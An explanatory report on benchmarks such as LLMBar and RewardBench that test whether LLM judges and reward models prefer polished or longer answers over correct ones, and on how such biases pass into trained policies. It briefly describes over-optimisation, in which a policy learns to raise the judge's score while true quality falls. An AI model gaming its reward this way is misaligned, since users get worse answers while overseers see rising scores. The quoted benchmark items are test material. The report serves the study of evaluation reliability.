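# Benchmarks that test whether LLM judges are swayed by superficial features, and what their scores say about a judge used in training

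## LLM judges, superficial cues and how verdicts become training rewards

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or fine-tuned to score a response or pick the best of several. Developers use LLM judges because open-ended requests, such as one for a travel blog post, have no answer key, and because paying people to compare responses is slow and expensive. Developers can also use the verdicts to train a model, called the policy, to write more responses of the kind the judge rates highly. The policy then also learns from the judge's errors.

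*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of using LLMs as judges and described three set-ups. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single answer grading, it marks one answer, for instance from 1 to 10. Reference-guided grading adds a model solution to the prompt. Ranking many models by pairwise comparison takes a lot of comparisons, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single marks can miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes.

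A reward model does a similar job without written instructions or an explanation. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers train it on preference data, which consists of prompts with two or more responses ranked from better to worse. The rankings may come from people, but *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also lists language model judgments among the usual sources, so an LLM judge can supply the labels used to train a reward model.

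LLMBar, a benchmark from *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023), includes a pair of responses to a user who asks what happened in Catalonia on 1 October 2017. The first reads, in full, "There was an independence referendum." The second is a fluent paragraph about Catalonia's location, language, importance to the Spanish economy and long dispute over secession, but it never mentions the vote. A judge could prefer the second response because it looks more careful, even though only the first answers the question.

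### From a score to a preference probability

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the probability that one item beats the other. For a prompt $x$, responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a score $r$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would change none of these probabilities, so a score of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt.

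Training uses the formula in reverse. The developer knows which response won and adjusts the reward model to make that outcome probable, by minimising the average of

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)$$

over the pairs. This loss is close to zero when the chosen response leads by a wide margin, and it grows steadily as the rejected one pulls ahead. Nothing in it refers to the reason for the preference. Suppose that the longer response won 62% of the pairs, and that a reward model could see nothing except which response was longer. The best fit would give the longer response a lead of $\ln(0.62/0.38)$, or about 0.49 points. Real reward models read the whole text, but they too can use length wherever it helps to predict the labels.

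### Three routes from verdict to trained model

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared several ways of learning from pairwise verdicts. They started from LLaMA 7B, a small open model they had fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations, and collected verdicts on pairs of its outputs.

Best-of-$N$ selection is the simplest way to use a verdict. The policy generates $N$ responses to a prompt, the judge or reward model ranks them, and the user receives the top one. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged and can only return responses of a kind the policy already sometimes writes. A developer can turn selection into training by fine-tuning the policy on the top-ranked responses, a method called expert iteration.

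Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on fixed pairs. With $y^+$ for the preferred response, $y^-$ for the rejected one, $p_\theta$ for the policy and $p_0$ for the model it started from, DPO maximises the average over the pairs of

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

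where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the score replaced by a measure of how much more likely the policy has become to write a response than it was at the start. Training therefore widens the gap between preferred and rejected responses. As *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes, a poorly trained reward model can do great harm to policy learning, and DPO removes that component. Any slant in the verdicts themselves remains, because the pairs carry it straight into the policy.

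Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, an update makes high-scoring responses more likely, and the cycle repeats. The quantity that PPO maximises is the average over the policy's own responses of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

The second term penalizes the policy for drifting away from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. DPO, in this form, needs verdicts only on responses that existed before training began, whereas PPO needs scores at each step for the policy's current responses, which may look unlike anything in the preference data.

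Human raters in the AlpacaFarm study compared the resulting models with Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time. The starting model won 44% of comparisons. Best-of-16 with a reward model trained on human labels won 51%, and PPO with human labels won 55%.

AI feedback can replace human feedback at two points in training. A language model can label the pairs that train a reward model or feed DPO, or it can score or rank the policy's new responses directly. *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early example of AI labelling, used no human labels for harmlessness, and crowd workers rated the resulting behaviour at least as good as that produced with such labels. Dubois and colleagues also ran PPO on labels from GPT-4, and human raters preferred that model to Davinci003 in 50% of comparisons, up from 44% but below the 55% achieved with human labels. Much of the appeal is the low cost, since Dubois and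 colleagues' simulated annotators cost about $6 per thousand comparisons, roughly a fiftieth of the price of crowd workers.

### What makes a cue superficial

A superficial cue is a feature of a response, or of its presentation, that should not change the verdict under the stated criterion. The usual candidates are length, tone, formatting and position in the prompt. Whether any feature is superficial depends on that criterion.

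Whether length is a superficial cue depends on the task. Another LLMBar prompt asks for a science project plan "as detailed as you can", so a judge would be right to mark down a two-line plan. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), a judge instead read arguments from rival models and had to work out which answer was true. The researchers told debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words and computed an Elo rating, a chess-style measure of strength, from the results. Ratings rose with word count, and GPT-4-Turbo, the judge, favoured longer arguments over shorter and more truthful ones. It was following a superficial cue, because extra words do not make a claim true.

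Many real criteria fall between these cases. The default MT-Bench prompt includes instructions to consider the responses' "level of detail" and not to let their length influence the evaluation. These instructions are compatible, because a response can be longer without being more detailed. But more detailed answers tend to be longer, so when a judge prefers the longer answer, we can't tell from the verdict whether it responded to the detail or the length.

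### Why agreement with human raters could not isolate cues

A meta-evaluation benchmark is a test set for evaluating judges. Early ones used human preference as the standard: researchers sampled pairs of outputs, asked people to choose between them, and counted how often the judge made the same choice. Judges did well by this measure. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 85% of MT-Bench votes, while humans agreed with each other on 81%.

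Zeng and colleagues objected that human preferences are too subjective for this purpose. They cited low agreement among raters, 66% in AlpacaFarm and 63% in MT-Bench, against a chance level of 50%. Their complaint about noisy labels is much stronger against AlpacaFarm than against MT-Bench. AlpacaFarm's 66% is the rate at which one crowd worker matched the majority vote of three others, and 50% is the right baseline for it. MT-Bench's 63% counts ties as a third possible verdict, so chance is 33%, and agreement on the same data is 81% without ties. For the MT-Bench ratings, Zheng and colleagues also recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, rather than crowd workers.

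Even where the labels are consistent, agreement with them cannot distinguish a judge that attends to substance from one that attends to appearance, because people and judges share some of the same preferences. Dubois and colleagues found that humans preferred the longer output 62% of the time and outputs with lists 69% of the time. For their simulated annotators, the figures were 64% and 63%. A program that always picked the longer output would thus have matched about 62% of the human preferences. The pool of simulated annotators, built from GPT-4 and two other models, reached 65%. The comparison is rough, since the 65% measures agreement with a majority of three people, but it suggests that a judge can score only slightly higher on agreement than a program that measures nothing but length.

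MT-Bench shows a similar pattern. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which describes a tool for analysing evaluation data, reports that answer length correlates strongly with win rate in the MT-Bench votes, for both human raters and GPT-4. Length may have swayed the raters, or better models may have written longer answers, which would produce the same correlation even if raters cared only about quality. With natural samples, we can't tell the two explanations apart.

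Under the AlpacaFarm guidelines, raters were to consider helpfulness, natural language and accuracy, then their own aesthetics, and finally to choose the output they preferred. By that criterion, favoring long answers is not a mistake. In one AlpacaFarm item, the task was to write a single yes-or-no question, and the outputs were "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?" The dataset records the first as better, so a judge that picks the second loses a point even though it made no error.

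### Adversarial pairs and perturbation tests

Later benchmarks are built to isolate cues, in two ways. One is the adversarial pair, which matches a response that meets the stated criterion with a worse response to the same prompt that looks better on the surface, as in the Catalonia example. The gold label, the verdict the benchmark treats as correct, follows from the criterion and not from a poll. The usual score is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the response with the gold label. Guessing gives 50%, and a judge that scores well below that is probably swayed by surface features, because one that could not tell the responses apart would score near 50%. A single wrong verdict is harder to interpret. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues on ten maths questions, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials, partly because the answers it was shown misled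 its own arithmetic. Giving it a solution it had worked out beforehand cut the failures to 3. Those errors had little to do with polish, but an accuracy score would count them the same way as errors that polish caused.

A perturbation test changes something that ought not to matter and checks whether the judge's verdict changes. The simplest version is the position swap, in which the judge sees the same two responses again in reverse order. When Zheng and colleagues tried this on pairs of similar answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. They also took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased items before the originals. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in 2. Those judges are long out of date, but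 *Judging the Judges* (2026), which uses a controlled set of 375 pairs, finds that verbosity bias still varies by model family, so a correction tuned on one provider's judge may fail on another's. CALM, a benchmark that came after Zheng and colleagues' tests, extends the method to many more kinds of alteration.

Perturbation tests often need no gold label, which makes them easier to run, but a judge can give stable verdicts without being accurate. For example, a judge that always picked the longer response would pass every position swap. The result also depends on how close the two responses are in quality. GPT-4's consistency rose from 65% to 99% when it compared answers from GPT-3.5 with those from the much weaker LLaMA-13B.

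Both designs test a judge on responses that someone else chose. In training, the policy generates the responses and shifts towards whatever scores well. Some cues matter less in training than on a benchmark. For example, position bias cannot affect a reward model that scores one response at a time. Length still matters, because a policy can always write more. In AlpacaFarm, the average output was 278 characters long before training, 570 under best-of-16 and 638 after PPO on simulated labels. Human raters liked the longer outputs of the models trained on human labels, but Dubois and colleagues still found invented facts in them and could not tell whether faithfulness had improved. If this kind of optimisation goes far enough, the judge's score can rise while true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. Malik and colleagues warn that choosing the reward model with the highest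 benchmark score does not ensure a good policy after training.

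## LLMBar, a test of instruction following against surface polish

LLMBar contains 419 pairs of responses and tests a single criterion, instruction following. Zeng and colleagues define this as parsing an open-ended instruction correctly and meeting its stated requirements. Only one response in each pair does this. The Natural set has 100 pairs, and the Adversarial set has the other 319, in which the response that fails usually looks better.

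The Natural pairs come from AlpacaFarm and LLMEval², a collection that combines 15 preference datasets. Zeng and colleagues discarded pairs with no objective winner, such as two near-identical refusals to hack someone's Facebook account, and edited others until one response was clearly right. In one AlpacaFarm pair, the task was to invert the sentence "The trees were covered with snow." The first response negated the sentence, the second said the snow was covered with trees, and the dataset's label favoured the second. They changed the task to ask for a syntactic inversion and replaced the second response with "Covered with snow were the trees." So the Natural set is closer to ordinary use than the Adversarial one, but it is still hand-edited.

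### Building the adversarial pairs

The four adversarial subsets differ in where the worse response comes from.

| Subset | Pairs | Source of the worse response |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 134 | An existing answer to a similar instruction in the same dataset |
| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's answer to a similar instruction that GPT-4 wrote |
| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4's attempt at a plausible but unhelpful answer |
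| Manual | 46 | The researchers' own construction |

A Neighbor pair starts from an instruction $I$ in one of three public collections, Alpaca, OpenAssistant or ShareGPT. The construction then has three steps.

1. Find the most similar instruction $I'$ in the same collection $D$ whose similarity to $I$ stays below a threshold $\epsilon$. Similarity here is the cosine between the two instructions' sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent their meaning:

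$$I' = \arg\max_{I'' \in D,\ \mathrm{sim}(I, I'') < \epsilon} \mathrm{sim}(I, I'')$$

2. Give $I$ to a weak model, an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B. Its output becomes the intended better response.
3. Take the collection's own answer to $I'$ as the worse response. That answer comes from a stronger source: OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in Alpaca, people in OpenAssistant, and ChatGPT in ShareGPT.

The threshold is meant to exclude paraphrases of $I$, since a good answer to a paraphrase would also be a good answer to $I$. The weak writer answers $I$ while the strong writer answers a different instruction, so the more polished answer tends to be the incorrect one.

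In one example, $I$ is "Calculate the surface area of a cube from the given side length 4", and the search returns a question about how to calculate the surface area of any cube. LLaMA-7B answered $I$ with "144". The dataset's answer to the general question is a two-sentence explanation that ends with the formula $6s^2$. The correct answer to $I$ is $6 \times 4^2 = 96$, so neither response answered $I$ correctly. Zeng and colleagues noticed this and changed 144 to 96, and the gold label in the finished pair marks the bare number as the better response.

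For the GPTInst subset, GPT-4 was asked to write a new instruction whose correct answer would resemble a correct answer to the original without being one. It mostly swapped a phrase, as when it changed a question about the expression "smaller fish to fry" to one about "bigger fish to fry". ChatGPT then explained the familiar idiom instead of the expression in the original question. These rewrites follow a few patterns, so the subset is less varied than Neighbor.

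GPT-4 was poor at the GPTOut task, and most of its attempts were either correct or obviously bad. Some of the labels that survived are debatable. In one pair, the user asks for a nickname. The response labeled worse offers "Nickname", and the one labeled better first asks for an interesting fact about the user. The label is defensible, but a judge could reasonably object that only the response labeled worse supplied a nickname. The Manual subset includes the Catalonia pair and the science-project prompt, where the worse response is a polished plan for building a time machine and a judge needs to know that nobody can build one.

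### The filter and the worse-than-chance scores

Zeng and colleagues then kept only the candidate pairs that were hard for ChatGPT. They showed each pair in both orders to four ChatGPT-based judges from AlpacaFarm, which gave eight verdicts per pair, and dropped the pair if more than half of the verdicts matched the intended label. They checked the remaining pairs by hand and edited or discarded those whose labels were not justified.

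The manual check matters because this kind of filter also collects labelling errors. It keeps pairs on which ChatGPT disagrees with the label, and ChatGPT may disagree because the label is wrong. In the cube example, the response labelled better still gave the wrong answer, 144, when the ChatGPT judges voted, so it was reasonable for them to prefer the other response, which gave a correct formula.

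The filter also pushes ChatGPT's own score down. If the filter used a judge that always gave the same verdict on a given pair, it would remove every pair the judge got right. The judge would then score 0% on the rest, whether it had been right on 80% of the candidates or 20%. ChatGPT's verdicts vary with the prompt and the order of the two outputs, and the June 2023 version scored 32.0% on the Adversarial set with a plain prompt, against 79.0% on the Natural set. The 32.0% is therefore not an estimate of how often polish misleads ChatGPT.

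LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, an open model from Meta, is better evidence. It was not used in the filtering and still scored 32.6%. The filtering may have indirectly lowered that score, because pairs that are hard for ChatGPT are likely to be hard for similar models, but 32.6% is well below chance. On the same filtered pairs, Google's PaLM 2 scored 60.7% and GPT-4 scored 73.1%.

Zeng and colleagues tested judges on every pair in both orders. Accuracy is the average over the two orders, and the positional agreement rate is the share of pairs on which the judge picked the same response both times. Together they give the share of pairs a judge got wrong in both orders, which is $(1+g)/2 - a$ for accuracy $a$ and agreement $g$. With the plain prompt, the 134 Neighbor pairs divide as follows.

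| Judge | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Verdict changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79 | 41 | 14 |
| PaLM 2 | 49 | 46 | 39 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 17 | 100 | 17 |
| ChatGPT (June 2023) | 6 | 92 | 36 |

LLaMA-2 chose the same answer on 117 of the 134 pairs (87%) when the order of the answers was swapped, but on 100 of those it chose the off-topic answer. A test that only checked consistency under swapping would have made it look almost as dependable as GPT-4.

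### GPT-4's score depends on the prompt

To see how well people do, Zeng and colleagues sampled 80 pairs and gave each to two of the paper's authors who had not helped curate the benchmark. The two agreed on 94% of the pairs, including 18 of 20 from the Natural set and 57 of 60 from the Adversarial set. The sample is small, so the 95% interval for agreement on the Adversarial set runs from about 86% to 98%. Agreement also differs slightly from accuracy, since two annotators who make independent errors and agree 95% of the time are each right about 97% of the time.

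GPT-4's accuracy on the Adversarial set, in per cent, varied a good deal with the instructions it received.

| Prompt | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual | Mean | Positional agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 | 73.1 | 89.0 |
| Rules | 78.7 | 86.4 | 77.7 | 80.4 | 80.8 | 91.0 |
| Rules, chain of thought | 75.0 | 83.2 | 74.5 | 73.9 | 76.6 | 87.6 |
| Rules, swap and synthesise | 77.6 | 88.0 | 73.4 | 81.5 | 80.1 | 96.0 |
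| Rules, discussion | 82.5 | 88.0 | 68.1 | 77.2 | 78.9 | 83.0 |
| Rules, metrics | 83.2 | 89.7 | 73.4 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 88.3 |
| Rules, reference | 80.6 | 87.5 | 77.7 | 84.8 | 82.6 | 88.0 |
| Rules, metrics, reference | 85.4 | 89.7 | 72.3 | 83.7 | 82.8 | 88.2 |

"Rules" adds a short list of principles to the prompt. The judge should first consider whether a response carries out the instruction, should mark down a response that contains more or less than the user asked for, and should ignore the order in which the responses appear. With "metrics", GPT-4 first writes up to three questions specific to the instruction, such as whether a response gives exactly three tips, then judges with them in mind. "Reference" is Zheng and colleagues' reference-guided grading, with a reference answer that GPT-4 writes itself. With "swap and synthesise", GPT-4 argues for a verdict in each order, then settles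 any conflict. In "discussion", several copies of the model debate in different roles.

The rules alone account for 7.7 of the 9.7 points between the plain prompt and the best one. One likely reason is that the plain prompt leaves out the criterion the human annotators used. They had to choose the output that better follows the instruction, while GPT-4 was told only to choose the one that is better for it. So some of GPT-4's apparent preference for polish may have come from a reasonable reading of a vague question. The rule against extra content also suits this benchmark, where the worse output often includes too much. It did no visible harm on the Natural set, where accuracy rose from 93.5% to 95.5%.

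Most of the improvement was on off-topic answers. Between the plain prompt and the full combination, the score rose by 21 points on Neighbor and 13 on GPTInst, but fell by 4 on GPTOut, a drop of only about two pairs. Zeng and colleagues had worried that GPT-4 might have an unfair advantage on GPTOut because it had written the worse responses in that subset. But GPTOut was GPT-4's weakest subset with the best prompt, so any such advantage was too small to show.

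In *RevisEval*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a similar benefit from references. GPT-4's accuracy on LLMBar rose from 72.6% without a reference to 79.9% with one that GPT-4 had written. On AlpacaFarm pairs with human preference labels, the same kind of reference lowered accuracy from 70.9% to 67.7%. A reference seems to help a judge check whether a response does the task, but to be less helpful for predicting which response people will like.

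Chain of thought, where the judge writes a brief explanation before its verdict, was the least useful addition. GPT-4 with rules scored 80.8% without it and 76.6% with it. Zeng and colleagues attribute the loss to the written reasoning, which they observed often favoured the polished response even more strongly. Their agreement figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. For GPT-4, the share of pairs judged wrongly in both orders rose from 14.7% to 17.2%, which fits their account, but the share where the verdict depended on the order also rose, from 9.0% to 12.4%. PaLM 2 lost 10 points with chain of thought, even though its share of pairs wrong in both orders fell from about 21% to 15%. Its share of verdicts that flipped with the order rose from 28% to 60%, so its loss came from position and not from polish. These results come from short explanations by 2023 models and may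 be a poor guide to judges that reason at length. The title of a later study, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), gives the opposite conclusion.

A judge that supplies rewards often has to score one response at a time. Zeng and colleagues also tested judges this way, on a scale from 0 to 9, and GPT-4 did about as well as in direct comparison, reaching 74.0% with the plain prompt and 82.4% with the full combination. ChatGPT gave both responses the same score on between 41% and 62% of the pairs, depending on the subset and prompt. In training, a tie would not push the policy towards either response.

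The LLMBar paper also includes a few harder sets, where a judge can fail for reasons other than polish. In two-digit addition in base 9, GPT-4 with rules picked the correct sum 21.3% of the time, and 93.5% of the time when it first wrote its own metrics and reference. It could do the sums but had not done them before judging. Another set added a wording requirement to each instruction and told the model to meet it even if quality suffered. GPT-4 scored 46.6% on this set with rules and 55.6% with the full combination. A reference is probably less useful here because seeing one text that meets the requirement doesn't reveal whether another does.

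### Newer judges and the remaining headroom

Zeng and colleagues found that models and prompts of very different strength scored similarly on three older benchmarks, including MT-Bench, but differently on LLMBar. In a later comparison by Zhang and colleagues, two judge models from other groups, PandaLM-7B and Auto-J-13B, each matched about 75% of human preferences on MT-Bench but scored 31.7% and 36.0% on LLMBar. Both had been fine-tuned on evaluation data, but this had not taught them to prefer the response that follows the instruction.

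Recent small judges do somewhat better. *VERA* (Xu, Razak and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on about 100,000 labelled comparisons. The resulting judges scored 56.1% and 55.0% on the Adversarial set. Further training with DPO on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, raised the scores to 59.6% and 57.1%. The paper's own method trains the same fine-tuned judges on the Arena votes but weights the examples differently. It compares the judge's internal activations on correct and incorrect verdicts, uses the difference to estimate how reliable each new verdict is, and makes the largest corrections where the judge was wrong and its estimated reliability was low. This method raised the scores to 65.0% and 70.2%. On the MT-Bench human judgments, the larger model's gain over DPO was much smaller, from 64.5% to 67.7%.

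In 2026, a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter judge still scores a little below GPT-4's 2023 score with the plain prompt. If careful people are right on 95% to 97% of the pairs, that judge is about 25 points below them, and GPT-4 with its best prompt was 12 to 14 points below. The frontier models of 2026 are much stronger than GPT-4 was and may be close to human accuracy. A very high score from one of them would need some caution, though, since the pairs have been public since 2023 and could be in its training data.

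Researchers now also use LLMBar for purposes other than ranking judges. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) studies how reliable individual verdicts are by having five open-weight models judge every item under six conditions, for 30 verdicts per item. RewardBench, a test set for reward models, reuses LLMBar pairs.

### How much weight the score can bear

With $n$ pairs and an accuracy of $p$, the 95% margin of error is roughly $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 80% accuracy, this is 4.4 points for all 319 adversarial pairs and 11.6 points for the 46 in the Manual subset. The gap between the plain prompt and the best prompt is well outside the margin, but the 2-point gap between rules alone (80.8%) and the full combination (82.8%) is within it. Because all the prompts were tested on the same pairs, comparisons between them are somewhat more precise than the margin implies.

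The reported Adversarial score is also the mean of four subset scores, weighted equally regardless of subset size, so one Manual pair counts almost three times as much as one Neighbor pair. If we weight every pair equally, GPT-4's score rises from 71.2% with the plain prompt to 84.5% with the best one, a gain of 13 points, compared with 10 in the published averages. Weighting subsets equally also widens the margin of error slightly, to 4.9 points.

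The larger limitation is that the worse response answers a different question in most of the pairs. This is the case in Neighbor and GPTInst, which together supply 226 of the 319 pairs, or 71%. A judge could do well on these by checking whether the response is on topic. That is a useful skill, but a response can address the right question and still be preferred when it shouldn't be, for example because it states an error confidently or pads a thin answer. LLMBar has few pairs of this sort, and Zeng and colleagues note that it leaves out factual correctness and multi-turn conversations.

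The score also can't show which cue misled the judge. In the Catalonia pair, for example, the worse response is longer, more fluent and more detailed. And because the worse response is the more polished one in most adversarial pairs, a judge biased towards plain, short answers could score well without understanding the instructions. The Natural set offers some protection against this, so the two scores are best read together.

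### Training on reward models that fail the test

Zeng and colleagues also tested two reward models from the AlpacaFarm project. The one trained on human labels scored 70.0% on the Natural set and 38.0% on the Adversarial set. The other, trained on labels from simulated annotators, scored 68.0% and 31.1%, and on Neighbor it preferred the correct response in only 17.9% of pairs. Both models therefore do worse than chance at picking the response that follows the instruction when the other response is more polished.

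The policy that Dubois and colleagues trained with PPO on human labels gained 11 points in win rate with human raters. Assuming that the released reward models are the ones used in these runs, that policy improved with a reward model that scored 38.0% on adversarial pairs, so a low score does not rule out useful training.

By contrast, human raters preferred the policy trained on simulated labels to Davinci003 in 43% of comparisons, no better than the starting model. With simulated annotators, its win rate rose from 37% to 47%. Training had made the policy's responses more appealing to annotators like those that labelled its training data, but not to people.

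Two reward models are too few to establish that a higher LLMBar score goes with a better policy. The difference between these two could also come from label noise, which could have lowered one reward model's LLMBar score and weakened the policy it trained, with no contribution from polish. Dubois and colleagues flipped a quarter of the simulated labels at random to imitate the inconsistency of human annotators, while the GPT-4 labels, used in the PPO run that reached 50%, came from one consistent annotator.

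The 11-point gain is also imperfect evidence of better instruction following. The raters were crowd workers, like those who labelled the training data. Such raters tend to like longer outputs, and PPO had made the outputs longer. Some of the gain may therefore reflect a preference for length, the kind of superficial preference that LLMBar penalises. Neither study measured whether the trained policy followed instructions more accurately.

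LLMBar may also exaggerate the danger early in training, because a policy that has already learned from demonstrations will usually attempt the question it was asked. Asked for the surface area of a cube with side 4, it might answer 144 in one sample and the correct 96 in another. It will seldom give a polished answer to a similar but different question, so the reward model rarely has to make the comparison it is worst at. This protection weakens as training goes on. In the AlpacaFarm runs, which lasted 390 PPO steps, performance usually peaked very early, and with human labels the win rate then fell while the reward model's score kept rising.

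## RewardBench's Chat Hard section and reward models trained to pass it

In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) combined LLMBar's pairs with several other collections to make RewardBench, which became the standard benchmark for reward models. They tested more than 80 models on it and ranked them on a public leaderboard.

RewardBench has four main sections. Most of the 358 pairs in Chat match an answer from a strong model, such as GPT-4 Turbo, with one from a weaker model, such as Alpaca 7B. Safety checks whether a reward model prefers answers that refuse harmful requests and comply with harmless ones. Reasoning covers mathematics and code, where the wrong answer may differ from the right one by a token or two. Chat Hard covers trick questions and answers to subtly different instructions, and is the section where polish is most likely to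 mislead a reward model. The overall score is a weighted average of these four sections and a fifth component, taken from older preference test sets, which has half the weight of each of the others.

### What goes into a Chat Hard score

| Source of the pairs | Pairs | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 37 | 8% |
| LLMBar Natural | 100 | 22% |
| LLMBar Neighbor | 134 | 29% |
| LLMBar GPTInst | 92 | 20% |
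| LLMBar GPTOut | 47 | 10% |
| LLMBar Manual | 46 | 10% |

Chat Hard consists of all of LLMBar plus 37 pairs from MT-Bench. Each MT-Bench pair has one answer rated 7 or 8 and one rated 5 or 6, so the difference in quality is fairly small.

The reward model scores the two responses separately, and the pair counts as correct if the better response gets the higher score. A margin of 0.01 counts the same as a margin of 5, although the two would have quite different effects in PPO.

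Chat Hard gives every pair equal weight, whereas Zeng and colleagues gave the four adversarial subsets equal weight. A Chat Hard score is also not directly comparable with an LLMBar Adversarial score because 30% of Chat Hard's pairs are not adversarial. A reward model that gets 90% of those ordinary pairs right and guesses on the adversarial ones would score 62%. A reward model that does worse than chance when polish and correctness conflict can therefore still score in the high fifties, a little above chance.

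### Good reward models that preferred the wrong answer

The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the models that Lambert and colleagues tested.

| Model | Chat | MT-Bench pairs | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 96.9 | 86.5 | 93.0 | 67.9 | 77.2 | 66.0 | 69.6 | 76.8 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 57.3 | 67.6 | 71.0 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 46.8 | 71.7 | 70.2 |
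| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 95.8 | 70.3 | 75.0 | 71.6 | 25.0 | 51.1 | 47.8 | 58.3 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 96.9 | 91.9 | 91.0 | 31.3 | 39.1 | 76.6 | 47.8 | 57.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 95.8 | 83.8 | 74.0 | 44.0 | 17.4 | 53.2 | 45.7 | 49.6 |

Starling-RM-34B had the fifth-highest overall score among the open models in the paper. It was right on 91% of the ordinary Chat Hard pairs but only 43% of the adversarial ones. The larger version of Prometheus 2, an open model fine-tuned to act as a judge, scored 93.0% on Chat but only 47.1% on Chat Hard.

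Lambert and colleagues attribute the low scores to the subtlety of the pairs. The two answers are often similar in style but on slightly different subjects, and most reward models have trouble noticing that an answer concerns a related object or a changed context. This can only be part of the explanation, because a model that merely overlooked the change of subject would score near 50%, and Zephyr scored 17% on GPTInst. They also describe the rejected responses as superficially high in quality, which explains the rest. The change of subject is too small for the reward model to penalise, so it prefers the better-written answer.

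Qwen1.5-14B-Chat is a chat model trained with DPO, and Lambert and colleagues scored each response by how much more probable DPO had made it. Qwen got roughly 70% of the adversarial pairs right, about as many as ArmoRM, but it scored only 57.3% on Chat, where the better answer usually comes from the stronger writer. Its scoring may favor polished writing very little, or even penalize it slightly, which would help on Chat Hard but be a serious handicap nearly everywhere else. A high Chat Hard score is therefore evidence of good judgment only when the Chat score is also high.

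### Scores from 2024 to 2026

ArmoRM scored highest on Chat Hard among the leading models in the original paper, at 76.8%. In *OffsetBias* (July 2024), Park, Jwa and colleagues raised the score of an existing reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, from 65.1% to 80.7% by adding a small set of specially made training pairs. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports Chat Hard results for several prompted and fine-tuned judges.

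| Year | Judge | Kind | Chat Hard | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Prompted | 58.9 | Lambert and colleagues |
| 2024 | FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | Reward model | 65.1 | Lambert and colleagues |
| 2024 | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model | 76.8 | Lambert and colleagues |
| 2024 | FsfairX with OffsetBias data | Reward model | 80.7 | Park and colleagues |
| 2026 | Qwen3-8B | Prompted | 64.6 | Yue and colleagues |
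| 2026 | RRM-32B | Fine-tuned judge | 73.3 | Yue and colleagues |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Prompted | 80.1 | Yue and colleagues |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash with written guidance | Prompted | 87.6 | Yue and colleagues |

The best reward models had passed these figures by 2025. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B with an overall RewardBench score of 95.1. If that is the plain average of the four main sections, the model scored at least 80% on Chat Hard, and more likely around 90%, since 80% would require perfect scores on the other three.

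Prompted judges improved more slowly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general-purpose model from 2026, did about as well as the 8-billion-parameter reward model that Park and colleagues trained two years earlier. DeepSeek-V4-Flash isn't among the strongest models of 2026, so prompted judges can probably do better. But nobody would expect the older, far smaller reward model to judge as well in general, which suggests that its training data gave it an advantage specific to this kind of test.

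Similar caution applies to the 87.6% in the last row. Yue and colleagues took 100 cases from each RewardBench section and had a language model study the judge's attempts at them, then write a page of guidance with a procedure for comparing answers and a list of principles. They tested the judge with this guidance on the remaining cases. The judge's weights did not change and the test cases were new to it, but LLMBar's construction methods had produced most of the test cases as well as the pairs the guidance was based on.

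### Six biases and 80 test items

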